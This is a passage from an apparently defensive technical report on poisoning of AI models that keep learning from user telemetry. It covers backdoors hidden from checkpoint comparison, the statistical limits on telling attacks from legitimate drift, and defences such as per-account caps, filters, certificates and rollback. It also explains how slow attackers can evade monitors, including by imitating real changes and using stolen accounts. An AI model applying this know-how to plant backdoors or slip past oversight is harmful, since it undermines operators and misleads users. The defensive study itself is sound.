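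The traces seem to arise because the training is narrow. When every example concerns baking, the model can reduce its training error by always leaning slightly towards baking. Minder and colleagues found that adding one part of unrelated text to ten parts of fine-tuning data weakened the traces significantly. With equal parts, no agent averaged above the grade for naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

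Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, let an operator watch for a chosen trait, such as sycophancy. Kaplan describes them as directions that distinguish a model's activations when its responses show the trait from those when they don't. The operator tracks how far each checkpoint has moved along those directions. A newer method of this kind separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, including on types of training data that its developers hadn't used to build it. In Kaplan's experiments, the newer method's readings moved steadily with the share of harmful advice, even in the reasoning model whose answers had barely changed.

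That is the best argument for examining activations as well as answers. Examining activations only works for traits on the operator's list, though, and a preference for one software library is unlikely to be on it.

More ambitious methods try to list every feature that has changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models and show which features differ. Another method, SAE-Track, trains a sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder so that the features stay matched. It could suit a model that updates continually, but each new checkpoint adds to the training required. According to the review, the features may not faithfully represent what the model computes.

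*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods at all three levels on several backdoored versions of one model, measuring how highly each method ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour. The best weight-based method put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Some changes to the training hid backdoors from the output and activation methods but not from the weight methods, and others hid them from the weight methods but not from the other two, so no single method withstood both kinds of change. However, making these changes requires control over the training, which an outsider who writes to telemetry doesn't have.

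Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and one method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control. The method had detected what the model trained on, whether or not there was a backdoor. Unpoisoned telemetry is full of unusual words, so an operator should expect many false positives of this kind.

### One concentrated fine-tune or many small updates

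The detection rates for weights and activations all come from tests on concentrated changes. In the main experiments, researchers fine-tuned a finished model once on a data set they had chosen and compared the result with the original. A model under slow attack would have gone through hundreds of updates, each with a little planted data mixed into honest data on thousands of subjects.

TRACE's lowest harmful share was 1% of the training examples, which is 100 times the share in the earlier example of the obscure software library, where the attacker supplied 100 of a million reactions. The activation traces in Minder and colleagues' experiments faded when half of the training data was unrelated, and in telemetry almost all of the data would be unrelated. Bao and colleagues note that their work doesn't cover reinforcement learning or training in several stages, both of which Composer's updates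 involve.

One result is more encouraging for comparisons with an old ancestor. Minder and colleagues compared some narrowly fine-tuned models with a version from before chat training, and the agent still did about equally well, even though the difference also included all the wanted changes from chat training. But the narrow training came last and in one block, whereas a slow attacker's examples arrive mixed with everyone else's, and such mixing weakened the traces.

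Comparing a checkpoint with a much earlier one should help if the attacker's steps keep pointing in the same direction, as in the calculation with 144 updates. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a language model over many mixed updates. An operator could test it by extending the earlier test with planted examples to a few dozen cycles and checking which comparisons detect them.

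### Backdoors that provably escape comparison

Testing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who controls training can hide a backdoor from any test that runs in a reasonable amount of time. The attacker uses a secret key to alter any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

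One construction uses digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier. The model checks each input for a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key, and the backdoor activates when it finds one. Even a defender who can query both the original model and the backdoored one can't feasibly find an input on which they differ, so comparing outputs fails no matter how many prompts the defender uses. The backdoor can also survive ordinary further training. The guarantee of undetectability covers only tests of behaviour, and a defender who can inspect the model's internals may still find the signature check.

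A defender cannot detect the other construction, even with the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training program on the normal data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, one of them about lattices. Nobody has extended this proof to a large language model that trains on telemetry.

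An outsider who sends ratings and clicks can't insert a signature check or choose the training program's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, because known statistical defences can find traces of them. The theorem matters more for an operator who starts from someone else's model, since the trusted ancestor could already contain a backdoor that no comparison with later checkpoints would reveal.

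Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training data, a defender can reconstruct the rule with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. This is because training the backdoor into the model amounts to learning the rule from examples, and the defender can run the same training. The result extends to poisoned preference ratings, and experiments on four language models agreed with it. But the defender needs correctly labelled examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. An operator who doesn't yet know that there is a backdoor has none, and will usually get them only from deliberate attempts to break the model or after an incident.

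## Deciding whether a shift is malicious or legitimate

Monitoring, source tracing and checkpoint comparison can show that something has changed, but the operator also needs to know the cause to respond sensibly. In the hardest cases, no test on the telemetry alone can identify it, so the operator has to look for evidence elsewhere.

### Why no test can separate identical streams

In the earlier example based on Cursor's simplified reward, honest developers accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time. Suppose the rate rises to 25%. A bug fix in the software library involved may have made the suggestions work more often, or one in sixteen reactions may now come from an attacker's accounts, which always accept. If the telemetry records only acceptances and rejections, both explanations predict the same data.

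The general argument has three steps:

1. A test on the data stream is a rule that takes the recorded data and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Nothing outside the data affects the result.
2. Suppose that an attacker can produce each possible stream with the same probability as honest users would after a real change. The test then raises an alarm equally often in both cases.
3. A test that catches 90% of such attacks therefore also raises a false alarm for 90% of the real changes they imitate.

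The argument applies to every possible test, so a cleverer algorithm doesn't help.

Most imitations are imperfect, and a standard result in statistics gives the best performance that any test can achieve against them. Let *P* be the probability distribution of streams after a real change, and *Q* the distribution under attack. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any set of streams *A*:

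TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Every test satisfies

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(*P*, *Q*).

Suppose *P* is the distribution of streams after a real change, *Q* is the distribution under attack, and *A* is the set of streams that trigger the alarm. The false alarm rate is *P*(*A*) and the miss rate is 1 − *Q*(*A*), so they sum to 1 − [*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)]. The bracketed difference can't exceed the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, so the sum is at least 1 minus that distance. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) also shows that a test reaches this limit if it raises an alarm whenever the stream is at least as likely under attack as after a real change.

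For example, suppose a monitor classifies each week's acceptance rate as low, medium or high. After a real change, these occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and under attack they occur 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.1, so the two error rates add up to at least 90%. Raising an alarm in every "high" week reaches this limit, with 20% false alarms and 70% misses. Never raising an alarm is only slightly worse, with a total of 100%.

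Collecting more data helps only if an attack and a legitimate change would produce different distributions. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proved that with *n* independent events, a test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most *n* times the total variation distance for one event. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) shows that this distance, like the KS measure, can't exceed the attacker's share of the data. So if the attacker's share is 0.01% and nothing else has changed, a test needs at least 9,000 events, and usually far more, for its detection rate to exceed its false alarm rate by 90 percentage points. A large operator has that much data and can eventually detect the change. But if a legitimate change would have produced the same data, the distance is zero, and the detection rate can't exceed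 the false alarm rate no matter how many events the operator collects.

An attacker can also imitate a small legitimate change by controlling only a small share of the data. Wang and colleagues showed that if two distributions are a distance *δ* apart, an attacker who alters a fraction *δ* of the examples, on average, can make data from one look exactly like data from the other. In the Cursor example, the attacker would turn 5% of all reactions from rejections into acceptances. An outsider can only add reactions, so they need a slightly larger share, the one in sixteen (6.25%) given earlier.

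### Two arguments that poisoning is always detectable

*ASSET* (2023), which presents a method for finding backdoor examples, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. It argues that if poisoned examples don't occur naturally in clean data, the two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1 and a perfect detector exists. That condition is reasonable for photographs with an artificial patch in one corner. It is less reasonable for user feedback, because an attacker's thumbs-up is the same kind of event as anyone else's.

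In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved that a statistical test can detect effective poisoning of a data set, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. On two standard image data sets, the test's error rates were within about 1.2 percentage points of the best existing method's.

This doesn't contradict the argument about identical streams, because the proof assumes that clean data is "exchangeable", meaning that shuffling its order wouldn't change its probability. Drifting telemetry breaks this assumption even without an attacker, because its order matters. Esfandiari and colleagues also exclude time series, and their main definition covers attackers who alter existing examples, not those who add new ones. For both reasons, the theorem doesn't cover an outsider who sends false ratings to a model that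 keeps learning.

Fraud detection is closer to the telemetry problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that fraudsters change their methods while still matching the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, so a monitor that examines only inputs can't detect them.

### What real attackers cannot easily imitate

The argument about identical streams assumes a nearly perfect attacker. A real attacker needs enough accounts to supply the planted share, and their activity has to look legitimate in every field the operator records, such as the time of day, the country, the programming language and the code the developer writes next. In principle, recording another field never makes an attack harder to detect, because a test can ignore fields that don't help.

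Real attackers also can't see other users' telemetry. They can only watch how the model responds to their own accounts, so they have to guess what a legitimate change would look like. When a library fixes a bug, developers probably accept more suggestions that use it, but they may also ask about the new version and delete old workarounds. An attacker who only adds acceptances leaves out those questions and deletions. Attackers also have to keep up the attack for months, often without knowing whether it works.

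The attacker's data must also push the model towards their goal, as well as look honest. The operator therefore only needs to compare a suspicious shift with legitimate changes that would push the model the same way. It is hard to think of a legitimate reason for experienced travellers to start preferring a scam flight provider. But a slight preference for one working software library over another has plenty of innocent explanations, so an attacker with a modest commercial goal is much harder to identify.

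Korycki and Krawczyk, whose drift detector resisted short bursts of false data, assume that a legitimate change takes up a growing share of the stream, while attacks tend to be periodic and make up a small part of it. That may be true of crude attacks, but a slow attacker can gradually increase the share of planted data and avoid any periodic pattern.

They also describe attacks that hide a real change in users' behaviour. The attacker sends data that contradicts the change as it happens, so the model adapts slowly or not at all. The stream may then look unusually stable and raise no alarm, so the operator has to learn of the change from another source.

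### Evidence from outside the stream

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) classifies drift by what changed in the system that generates the data, such as outside influences or the mechanisms that relate its variables. The usual definition of concept drift leaves out the cause. A defender needs to distinguish between causes because false ratings change how the ratings arise without changing what honest users want.

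*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the cause of a shift matters even when there is no attacker. In its example, a music streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave, and the subscribers' recorded activity falls. They may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a fault may have stopped the service from matching some subscribers to their listening records, so the system fills in zeros even though their risk of leaving hasn't changed.

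Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tested two ways of estimating the model's performance, scored from 0 to 1, without new labels. A method that assumes the subscribers changed was off by 0.01 when they had changed and by 0.16 when the recording fault was the cause. A method that assumes the recording changed was off by 0.05 for the fault and by 0.41 for the real change in listening. Analysts can't tell which method to trust from the activity figures alone, but they can from a log of failed matches. Similar outside evidence can help distinguish poisoning from legitimate drift, although an attacker will try to fake it.

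Source tracing provides evidence about who sent the data. For example, it can show that a rise in acceptance comes mainly from new accounts on shared devices. But an attacker can imitate ordinary customers by using older or stolen accounts.

**Trusted labels** improve both the monitoring of incoming data and the comparison of checkpoints. In the Cursor example, the operator's staff can run a sample of the suggestions. If a bug fix caused the rise in acceptance, the suggestions should work more often than before. An attacker can't easily fake that result, but they can choose a goal that running the code wouldn't reveal, such as promoting one of two libraries that both work. The attacker may also use up the labelling budget. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that planted examples can look new and informative, so the system asks experts to label them. This takes time and money even if the experts recognise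 the examples as malicious.

Using a language model to supply the labels is cheaper but much less reliable. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took real conversations in which users had objected to an answer. They had a model revise each answer twice, once with the objection and once without it. They then selected the cases in which only the revision that used the objection fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model to choose the better revision. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions, and in 54% when a small model had.

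Those figures are uncertain because they rely on an automatic check of whether a revision fixed the problem, and human reviewers agreed with that check only weakly on real conversations. Agreement was strong in a second experiment with planted errors, where the language model chose the corrected revision 55% and 81% of the time. Either way, the model often missed problems that users had noticed. An operator who replaced user feedback with such a model would lose useful information, and one who used it to check the feedback might reject honest corrections.

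Monitoring can show when the data changed, and checkpoint comparison can show when the model did. The operator can then look for a matching real-world event, such as a product launch, a holiday, a new library version or a change in the pipeline. But a match is easy to find by chance. If 40 relevant events happen at random times during a year, there is a 54% chance that at least one falls in the week before any given shift. A convincing explanation should therefore also predict which users and topics changed, and roughly by how much. An attacker can also start a campaign just after a real event, or create an event to provide cover. For example, someone who wants a coding model to recommend their library can release a new version of it.

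**Replication across independent groups.** A change in the world usually affects many largely unrelated groups of users, whereas an attacker has accounts in only some of them. Once source tracing has identified the groups, the monitor can look for the same shift in each one.

In the earlier example of a rare topic with 200 honest reactions, 14 false acceptances raised the acceptance rate from 20% to about 25%. Suppose the honest reactions come from 20 customer companies, ten from each. If the false ones all come from accounts at one company, that company's rate jumps to 67% while the other 19 stay at about 20%. To make the rise look general, the attacker needs accounts in most of the 20 companies. If employers issue the accounts, getting them is far harder than opening 14 free ones.

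The operator can also compare checkpoints by training one small copy of the model on data from half of the companies and another on data from the rest. If only one copy develops the new preference, the cause is probably confined to that copy's half of the data.

A legitimate shift may not replicate across groups, because some changes are local, such as a new law in one country, and a group with ten reactions per cycle varies a lot by chance. An attack can also spread to honest groups, because busy developers at all 20 companies may accept the library that the model now recommends. The most informative data comes from before the model changed, or from users who still have an older checkpoint.

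Comparing checkpoints can show what the model now favours, which helps the operator work out who benefits from the shift. Identifying a beneficiary is weak evidence of malice by itself, since almost any change in recommendations benefits somebody. An attacker can also disguise the motive by promoting several products at once, or frame a competitor by promoting its product clumsily enough for the operator to notice.

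### How much evidence an alarm needs

Even good evidence of an attack can leave an attack unlikely if legitimate changes are much more common. Suppose legitimate changes cause 50 alarms a year, and an attack happens once every five years and always triggers an alarm. Over five years, the operator gets 250 alarms from legitimate changes and one from an attack, so before any investigation, the odds that a given alarm comes from an attack are 1 to 250.

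Each piece of evidence changes the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under attack ÷ chance of the evidence after a legitimate change).

Suppose an investigator finds an unusual number of new accounts among the sources. If this happens in 60% of attacks and 3% of legitimate changes, it is 20 times as likely in an attack. The odds of an attack rise to 20 to 250, a probability of about 7%. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises the probability to about 62%.

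The calculation depends heavily on whether the signals are independent. Suppose the second signal is a cluster of accounts on the same network. A company that hires 30 developers in one week produces both new accounts and a shared network, and it may also cause a legitimate shift if those developers all use the same library. If the second signal still appears in 60% of attacks but also in half of the legitimate cases that already show the first, it multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.2.

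| Evidence | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm alone | 1 to 250 | 0.4% |
| One signal that is 20 times likelier under attack | 20 to 250 | 7% |
| Two independent signals of that strength | 400 to 250 | 62% |
| Two signals that often share an innocent cause | 24 to 250 | 9% |

Evidence from different checks is less likely to share an innocent cause than evidence from a single check. A large hiring round can explain new accounts on a shared network, but it doesn't explain why the suggestions those accounts accept fail when staff run them.

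The starting odds are also very uncertain, because so few attacks are on record. Two independent signals imply an 89% probability that a shift is malicious if attacks happen once a year, but only 29% if they happen once every 20 years. An operator can measure how often a signal accompanies legitimate changes by reviewing old alarms. To measure how often it accompanies attacks, they will usually have to stage attacks on a copy of the system, and the testers may be less careful than a real attacker.

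A careful attacker tends to avoid all the obvious signals at once, so finding none of them is only weak evidence that the shift is legitimate. In this example, the absence of the first signal reduces the odds of an attack by a factor of only about 2.4, even if the attacker is no more careful than average.

### Users who coordinate to change a model

Estimating the probability of an attack assumes agreement on what counts as one. Researchers who study algorithmic collective action, in which users coordinate changes to their own data to steer a model, would dispute whether some cases are attacks.

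Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their model, a group pools its members' data, works out a strategy and tells each member how to change their own records. They concluded that a group of a very small fraction of users can have significant control over a platform's model. In their tests with language models trained on freelancers' résumés, success grew rapidly with the fraction of workers who took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

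In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied how fans could get a music service to recommend a little-known artist more often. Each fan adds one of the artist's songs to playlists they control, at a position chosen to influence the recommender. On a model released by a major streaming service, this worked for groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the strategy barely affected the quality of the service and left other users' recommendations largely intact.

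Source tracing would find real people with real listening histories, but the fans still chose the song's position in their playlists to change the model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* contrasts this "authentic" use of the platform with the artificial and sometimes malicious methods of attackers. If a record company secretly paid the same people to make the same changes to the same playlists, the telemetry would be identical, so no test on it could distinguish the paid campaign from the voluntary one.

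*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes collective action as technically close to data poisoning but not inherently adversarial, and often constructive in its aims. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes its work as closest to targeted poisoning and notes that earlier research had not considered several groups with different interests.

Several groups may also push a model in the same direction without a common organiser. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) notes that real collective action is usually fragmented in this way, and gives bounds on each group's success that the group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. This weakens the evidence from replication, because a shift that appears in several unconnected groups may still be deliberate.

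Fans already organise on a much larger scale than in these experiments. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites research on millions of fans who learn together how algorithms work and coordinate their actions to influence them.

A group that thinks the model is unfair is harder to classify. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) describes research in which members of a minority change the labels on their own data so that the model treats people more equally. If the operator measures accuracy against the old labels, the model may appear to get worse, though the members would say the old labels were the problem.

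TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reported in August 2026 on a growing online movement that aims to make AI systems less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. The article called data poisoning both an act of protest and a security concern. The activists may have principled motives and genuine accounts, but an operator and most users would reject the resulting change. The same could be true of the 4chan campaign against the CNN app, since some participants may sincerely have disliked the app.

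### Judging the intent or the result

One view is that a defender has to infer intent because the right response depends on it. If the operator removes an attacker's planted data, the attacker is likely to try again with different accounts, whereas a broken pipeline stays fixed once it is repaired. If an account sent false ratings about a library, its ratings on other topics are suspect too. Retraining on recent data suits legitimate drift but not an ongoing campaign. The visible change may also be only part of the attack, as with the dormant backdoors in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

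The opposing view is that a defender should judge only whether the change is wanted. Intent is often impossible to establish, and a mistaken accusation could lead an operator to ban sincere users. Harmful changes also need correcting when nobody intended them, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* applies a similar standard to systems that make risk decisions, under which a shift shouldn't trigger an intervention if it doesn't affect the quality of decisions, but needs detecting if it makes them worse, even if it is statistically subtle.

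This second approach still requires someone to decide which changes are wanted, and the people affected may disagree. A music service may want its recommendations to reflect what people choose to play, while fans want more exposure for an artist. A minority that relabels its data may want a fairer model, while the company wants one that matches its past decisions. When two software libraries both work, no trusted label can determine which one a coding model should recommend. The operator has to choose a policy, such as basing recommendations on users' independent choices and excluding organised campaigns. To apply that policy, the operator has to judge whether users coordinated, which again raises the question of intent.

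When an operator is deciding whether to release a checkpoint, judging the result of a shift seems better than judging the intent behind it. This covers attacks, activism and accidents, and the operator can often check the result with trusted labels, whereas the telemetry may contain no information about intent. Intent becomes more important afterwards, when the operator decides which data to keep, which accounts to investigate and whether to expect another attempt. An operator who can't establish intent can still reject a harmful change, but should be slower to punish the users who contributed to it.

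### What each check can show

| Case | Monitoring incoming data | Tracing sources | Comparing checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack from few sources | Often nothing against a rolling reference. A fixed reference for the affected topic may reveal a shift, but not its cause. | Usually the best check. A few accounts contribute repeatedly to the same topic. | May show growing change from a fixed ancestor if the tests cover the topic. |
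| Slow attack from many sources | The same shift, and it can look exactly like a legitimate change. | Counts per account look normal. Shared devices, timing or missing groups may still link the accounts. | Doesn't depend on the number of sources, so it may be the best chance of noticing the effect. It can't show who caused it. |
| Legitimate change | Often a clear alarm, sometimes with a known event to explain it. | Usually many established accounts in unrelated groups, though some real changes are local. | The model differs from the ancestor, and trusted new labels support its new answers. |
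| Harmful change without an attacker | May show a broken pipeline, or nothing if users' behaviour looks normal. | Ordinary users. Records of processing steps may reveal a fault. | The most likely check to reveal the harm, provided that a test measures it. |

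## Limiting the damage and recovering from it

An operator who can't tell an attack from a legitimate change can still limit how far any group of users can move the model. These limits apply to everyone, so they also slow the model's response to legitimate change. When the limits fail, the operator needs a way to return to a model that the attacker didn't influence.

### Capping each account's influence

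Suppose that 100 poisoned ratings are enough to plant a behaviour, as in one of the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, and that each account may contribute five ratings per cycle. The attacker needs 20 accounts to finish in one cycle. If the planted effect lasts between cycles, they can instead use one account for 20 cycles, which takes just over four days at Cursor's pace. A cap that resets every cycle therefore does almost nothing against a slow attack. A running cap of five ratings per account per year on any one topic works better, because the attacker would need 20 accounts to finish within a year, and a single account would take almost 20 years.

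The cap determines how many accounts an attack needs, and checks on new accounts make each one harder to get. If ratings count only once an account is 30 days old, a patient attacker can open 20 accounts and wait a month. The rule mainly helps after the operator has banned a batch of accounts, because the replacements take another month. If each account costs $20 a month, 20 accounts cost $400 a month, which might deter a prankster but not a company that wants a coding model to recommend its product. Identity checks are probably the biggest obstacle, since the attacker needs 20 people willing to lend their names. An attacker with stolen accounts can avoid all of these checks.

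Caps also discard honest information. A developer who reacts to 200 suggestions in a cycle loses 195 of those reactions under a cap of five. The operator can avoid this by keeping all 200 and giving them the combined weight of five. Age limits exclude new customers, who may be the first to use a new programming language or library. A running cap depends on sorting ratings into the correct topics, and an attacker's contrived prompts may end up in the wrong topic.

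### Clipping, filtering and robust averaging

Clipping shortens the gradient of any training example that would push the weights too far, so one unusual example can't move the model much. It helps less against a slow attacker, whose ratings look ordinary. Under Tab's simplified reward, for example, a false acceptance earns the same 0.75 as a real one. Clipping is more useful if the operator first adds up all the gradients from one account and then clips the total, which caps the account's influence directly.

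Robust averaging replaces the ordinary mean with a statistic that a minority can't move much, such as the median. In the earlier example with 20 customer companies, false acceptances from one company raised the overall acceptance rate enough for the model to start showing the suggestion. The median of the 20 companies' rates would have stayed at 20%. But it would also stay at 20% if a real improvement raised acceptance at nine of the companies, so the model would ignore a change that benefits almost half of its customers.

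Filters discard suspicious examples altogether. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied four defences for a simple classifier that updates after every example. Three are filters:

- The norm filter discards any input whose list of feature values is too large overall.
- The centroid filter discards inputs that are too far from the average of their labelled class.
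- The "slab" filter measures that distance only along the line between the two classes' averages.

The fourth defence lets the attacker choose inputs but has someone else label them. Wang and colleagues analysed it only in theory and found that it could be anything from useless to unbeatable, depending on how the labels relate to the attacker's goal. It doesn't suit ordinary telemetry, because the user's reaction is the label.

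The norm filter was the weakest. An attacker can always get past it with many small pushes in the same direction, and each halving of the remaining distance to the target takes roughly the same number of examples. The slab filter was the strongest, and in tests on four data sets it could block the attack while accepting 70% to 80% of clean examples.

Filters could be too strict even without drift. When 10% of the stream was poisoned, error rates were usually lowest if the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter settings discarded so much clean data that the classifier learned too slowly. The centroid and slab filters also took their class averages from a clean data set that the attacker couldn't alter. If users' behaviour changed, these filters would start to reject clean examples, but updating the averages from new telemetry would let the attacker shift them.

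Wang and colleagues also proved that the damage an attacker can do depends on the difficulty of the task. In one toy problem, any single clean example contains everything the classifier needs to learn. An attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In another, each clean example provides only one of 10,000 separate facts, and the same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Rare topics in telemetry resemble the second problem, because honest feedback on other topics does little to correct errors on the rare ones.

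A simpler filter rejects an example when the current model assigns its label a very low probability. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González tested this on handwritten digits in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (2019). An attack raised the rate of confusion between sixes and nines from 12% to 25% without the filter, and the filter completely prevented the rise. They warn that a strict threshold reduces the model's ability to follow natural drift, and that the filter forces attackers to become "more subtle and persistent", which slow-drift attackers already are.

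Their second defence blends a fast-learning model with a slow one. A clean validation set determines how much weight each model gets. During a sudden attack, the fast model's weight fell from 0.92 to 0.08, then returned to 0.92 once the model had recovered. The blend gives up little adaptation in normal times, provided the validation set is up to date. However, Collinge and colleagues recommend it for defending against bursts, and a months-long campaign would eventually move the slow model too.

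### Trusted data, delays and limits on total movement

The operator can add trusted examples to every update to counteract planted data. On the earlier rare topic, the attacker supplied 100 reactions and honest users 200, so the ceiling on the attacker's displacement in the averaging model was 0.5*r*. Adding 300 trusted examples on that topic lowers the ceiling to 0.2*r*. But the trusted examples also limit how far the model adapts to honest users. If their needs change and there is no attacker, the model moves only 40% of the way towards the new behaviour until someone updates the trusted examples. This defence therefore suits answers that should rarely change.

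Waiting before training on telemetry gives the operator time to gather other evidence about it. If the operator holds ratings for a week, it can drop those from accounts that turn out to be stolen or fraudulent. The attacker also has to wait a week to learn whether each attempt worked. In reinforcement learning with five-hour cycles, however, week-old reactions would be to a model about 34 versions old, and Cursor's method works best on data from the current version. A compromise is to delay only ratings from new accounts or on sensitive topics, so that adaptation slows only in those cases.

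Operators can also limit the model's total drift from a trusted checkpoint. KTO and DPO already keep the model close to a frozen copy. Replacing this copy with the latest checkpoint every cycle restrains only the drift within each cycle, while keeping the same copy for months also restrains the total. Similarly, if the running-average detector accepted only points within *r* of a fixed clean centre, an attacker could not move its average more than *r* from that centre, even with no honest data to pull it back.

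A limit on how far the weights can move in total applies equally to honest learning. In the earlier calculation with 144 updates, the attacker's steps added only about 3% to the total distance the weights moved, so a limit tight enough to stop those steps would stop almost all useful learning. Limiting specific behaviours is more practical. For example, the operator could require a person's approval before the model's rate of recommending any one library moves more than five percentage points from the rate in the trusted checkpoint. Real changes in developers' preferences would then have to wait for a reviewer.

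### Keeping some behaviours out of the feedback loop

Some decisions don't need to come from user feedback. A travel agent program could choose only from flight providers that staff have approved, and use ratings to rank them. The scam provider from the earlier example would never appear, however many five-star ratings it received. A coding service could scan every suggestion for missing security checks and train only on user reactions to code that passes.

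The operator then has to notice real changes without users' help. Users won't see a good new airline until somebody adds it to the list, and a scanner with outdated rules blocks code that has become acceptable. The separation is incomplete in a neural network, because feedback on one topic changes weights that affect others, so the protected behaviours still need testing at every release. An attacker can still make the model favour one approved provider over another, so this defence mainly limits the worst outcomes.

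### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

These experiments don't rule out a more effective attack than the ones tested. A certificate proves an upper limit on the damage from any attack that meets certain conditions, including untested ones. Most certificates assume that the attacker poisons a fixed data set once. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) extends them to an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each poisoned example accordingly.

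Let *V* be a function that gives every possible model a number, roughly how well placed that model is for future damage. Suppose that for every model and every example that the attacker may send,

expected *V*(next model) − *V*(current model) + damage(current model) ≤ *c*.

If we add this up over many steps, the *V* terms cancel except for the first and last, whose effect on the average shrinks towards zero. The long-run average damage therefore can't exceed *c*, even if an attacker does little harm for months to prepare a larger attack. The remaining work is to find a *V* that makes *c* as small as possible.

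Bose and colleagues did this for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They calculated certificates for attackers who supply 1% to 5% of the data in several image-classification tasks, and the three attacks they tried always did less damage than the certificate allowed. They also applied the method to a simple reward model, which predicts how helpful people will find an answer. The certificate became much worse when they chose the learning rate badly, or the strength of regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. A lower learning rate and stronger regularisation limit the attacker, but also limit what the model can learn from honest users.

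The proof assumes that honest data doesn't drift and that the operator knows an upper limit on the attacker's share. A cap on each account helps with the second assumption only if the operator can also limit the number of sybil accounts. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use a different method that does cover language models. They divide the training data into separate shards and train one model on each. The models then vote on every token. A poisoned example can corrupt only one model, so at worst it moves one vote from the leading token to the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by at least 2*k* + 1 votes, changing *k* training examples can't alter the result.

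Researchers trained an ensemble of 500 small models on 50,000 examples of choosing a software tool. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change about 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. But the time per answer rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, so running the ensemble at normal speed would require many processors.

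This guarantee also limits the influence of honest users. If all 500 models agree on a tool, 249 developers who have found a better one can't change the answer.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more stable than DPO. Their main experiments are weak evidence for this, because they used 500 shards for fine-tuning on tool choices and only 20 for DPO on conversations. With 20 shards, even a unanimous vote can't certify an answer against more than nine changes. Against nine changes, ordinary voting guaranteed the first token of a DPO-trained model's reply for 10% to 46% of prompts. In practice, the ensembles resisted attack much better than guaranteed. A published attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models, but less than 6% of the time against the 20-shard ensembles.

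For telemetry, it would make sense to assign whole accounts to shards, so that the guarantee covers a number of malicious accounts instead of a number of ratings. Each account would have to stay in its shard permanently, because if the operator reshuffled the accounts every cycle and kept updating the same models, one malicious account could eventually influence all of them. The operator would also need many shards. With random assignment, the 20 accounts in the cap example would land in about 13 of 20 shards, which is a majority, but in at most 20 of 500.

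### Freezing updates and finding a trusted checkpoint

If a harmful change gets through, the operator first stops training on new telemetry and suspends the automatic deletion of logs and old checkpoints. It can keep collecting telemetry for the investigation, and can deploy an older checkpoint if the current one is harmful enough. A long pause in training would leave a spam or fraud filter out of date.

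The operator next needs to find the last checkpoint from before the attack. If the planted behaviour has only grown over time, the operator can test the middle checkpoint, discard half of the range, and repeat. A model that saves a checkpoint every five hours has 432 after 90 days, and searching them this way takes nine tests.

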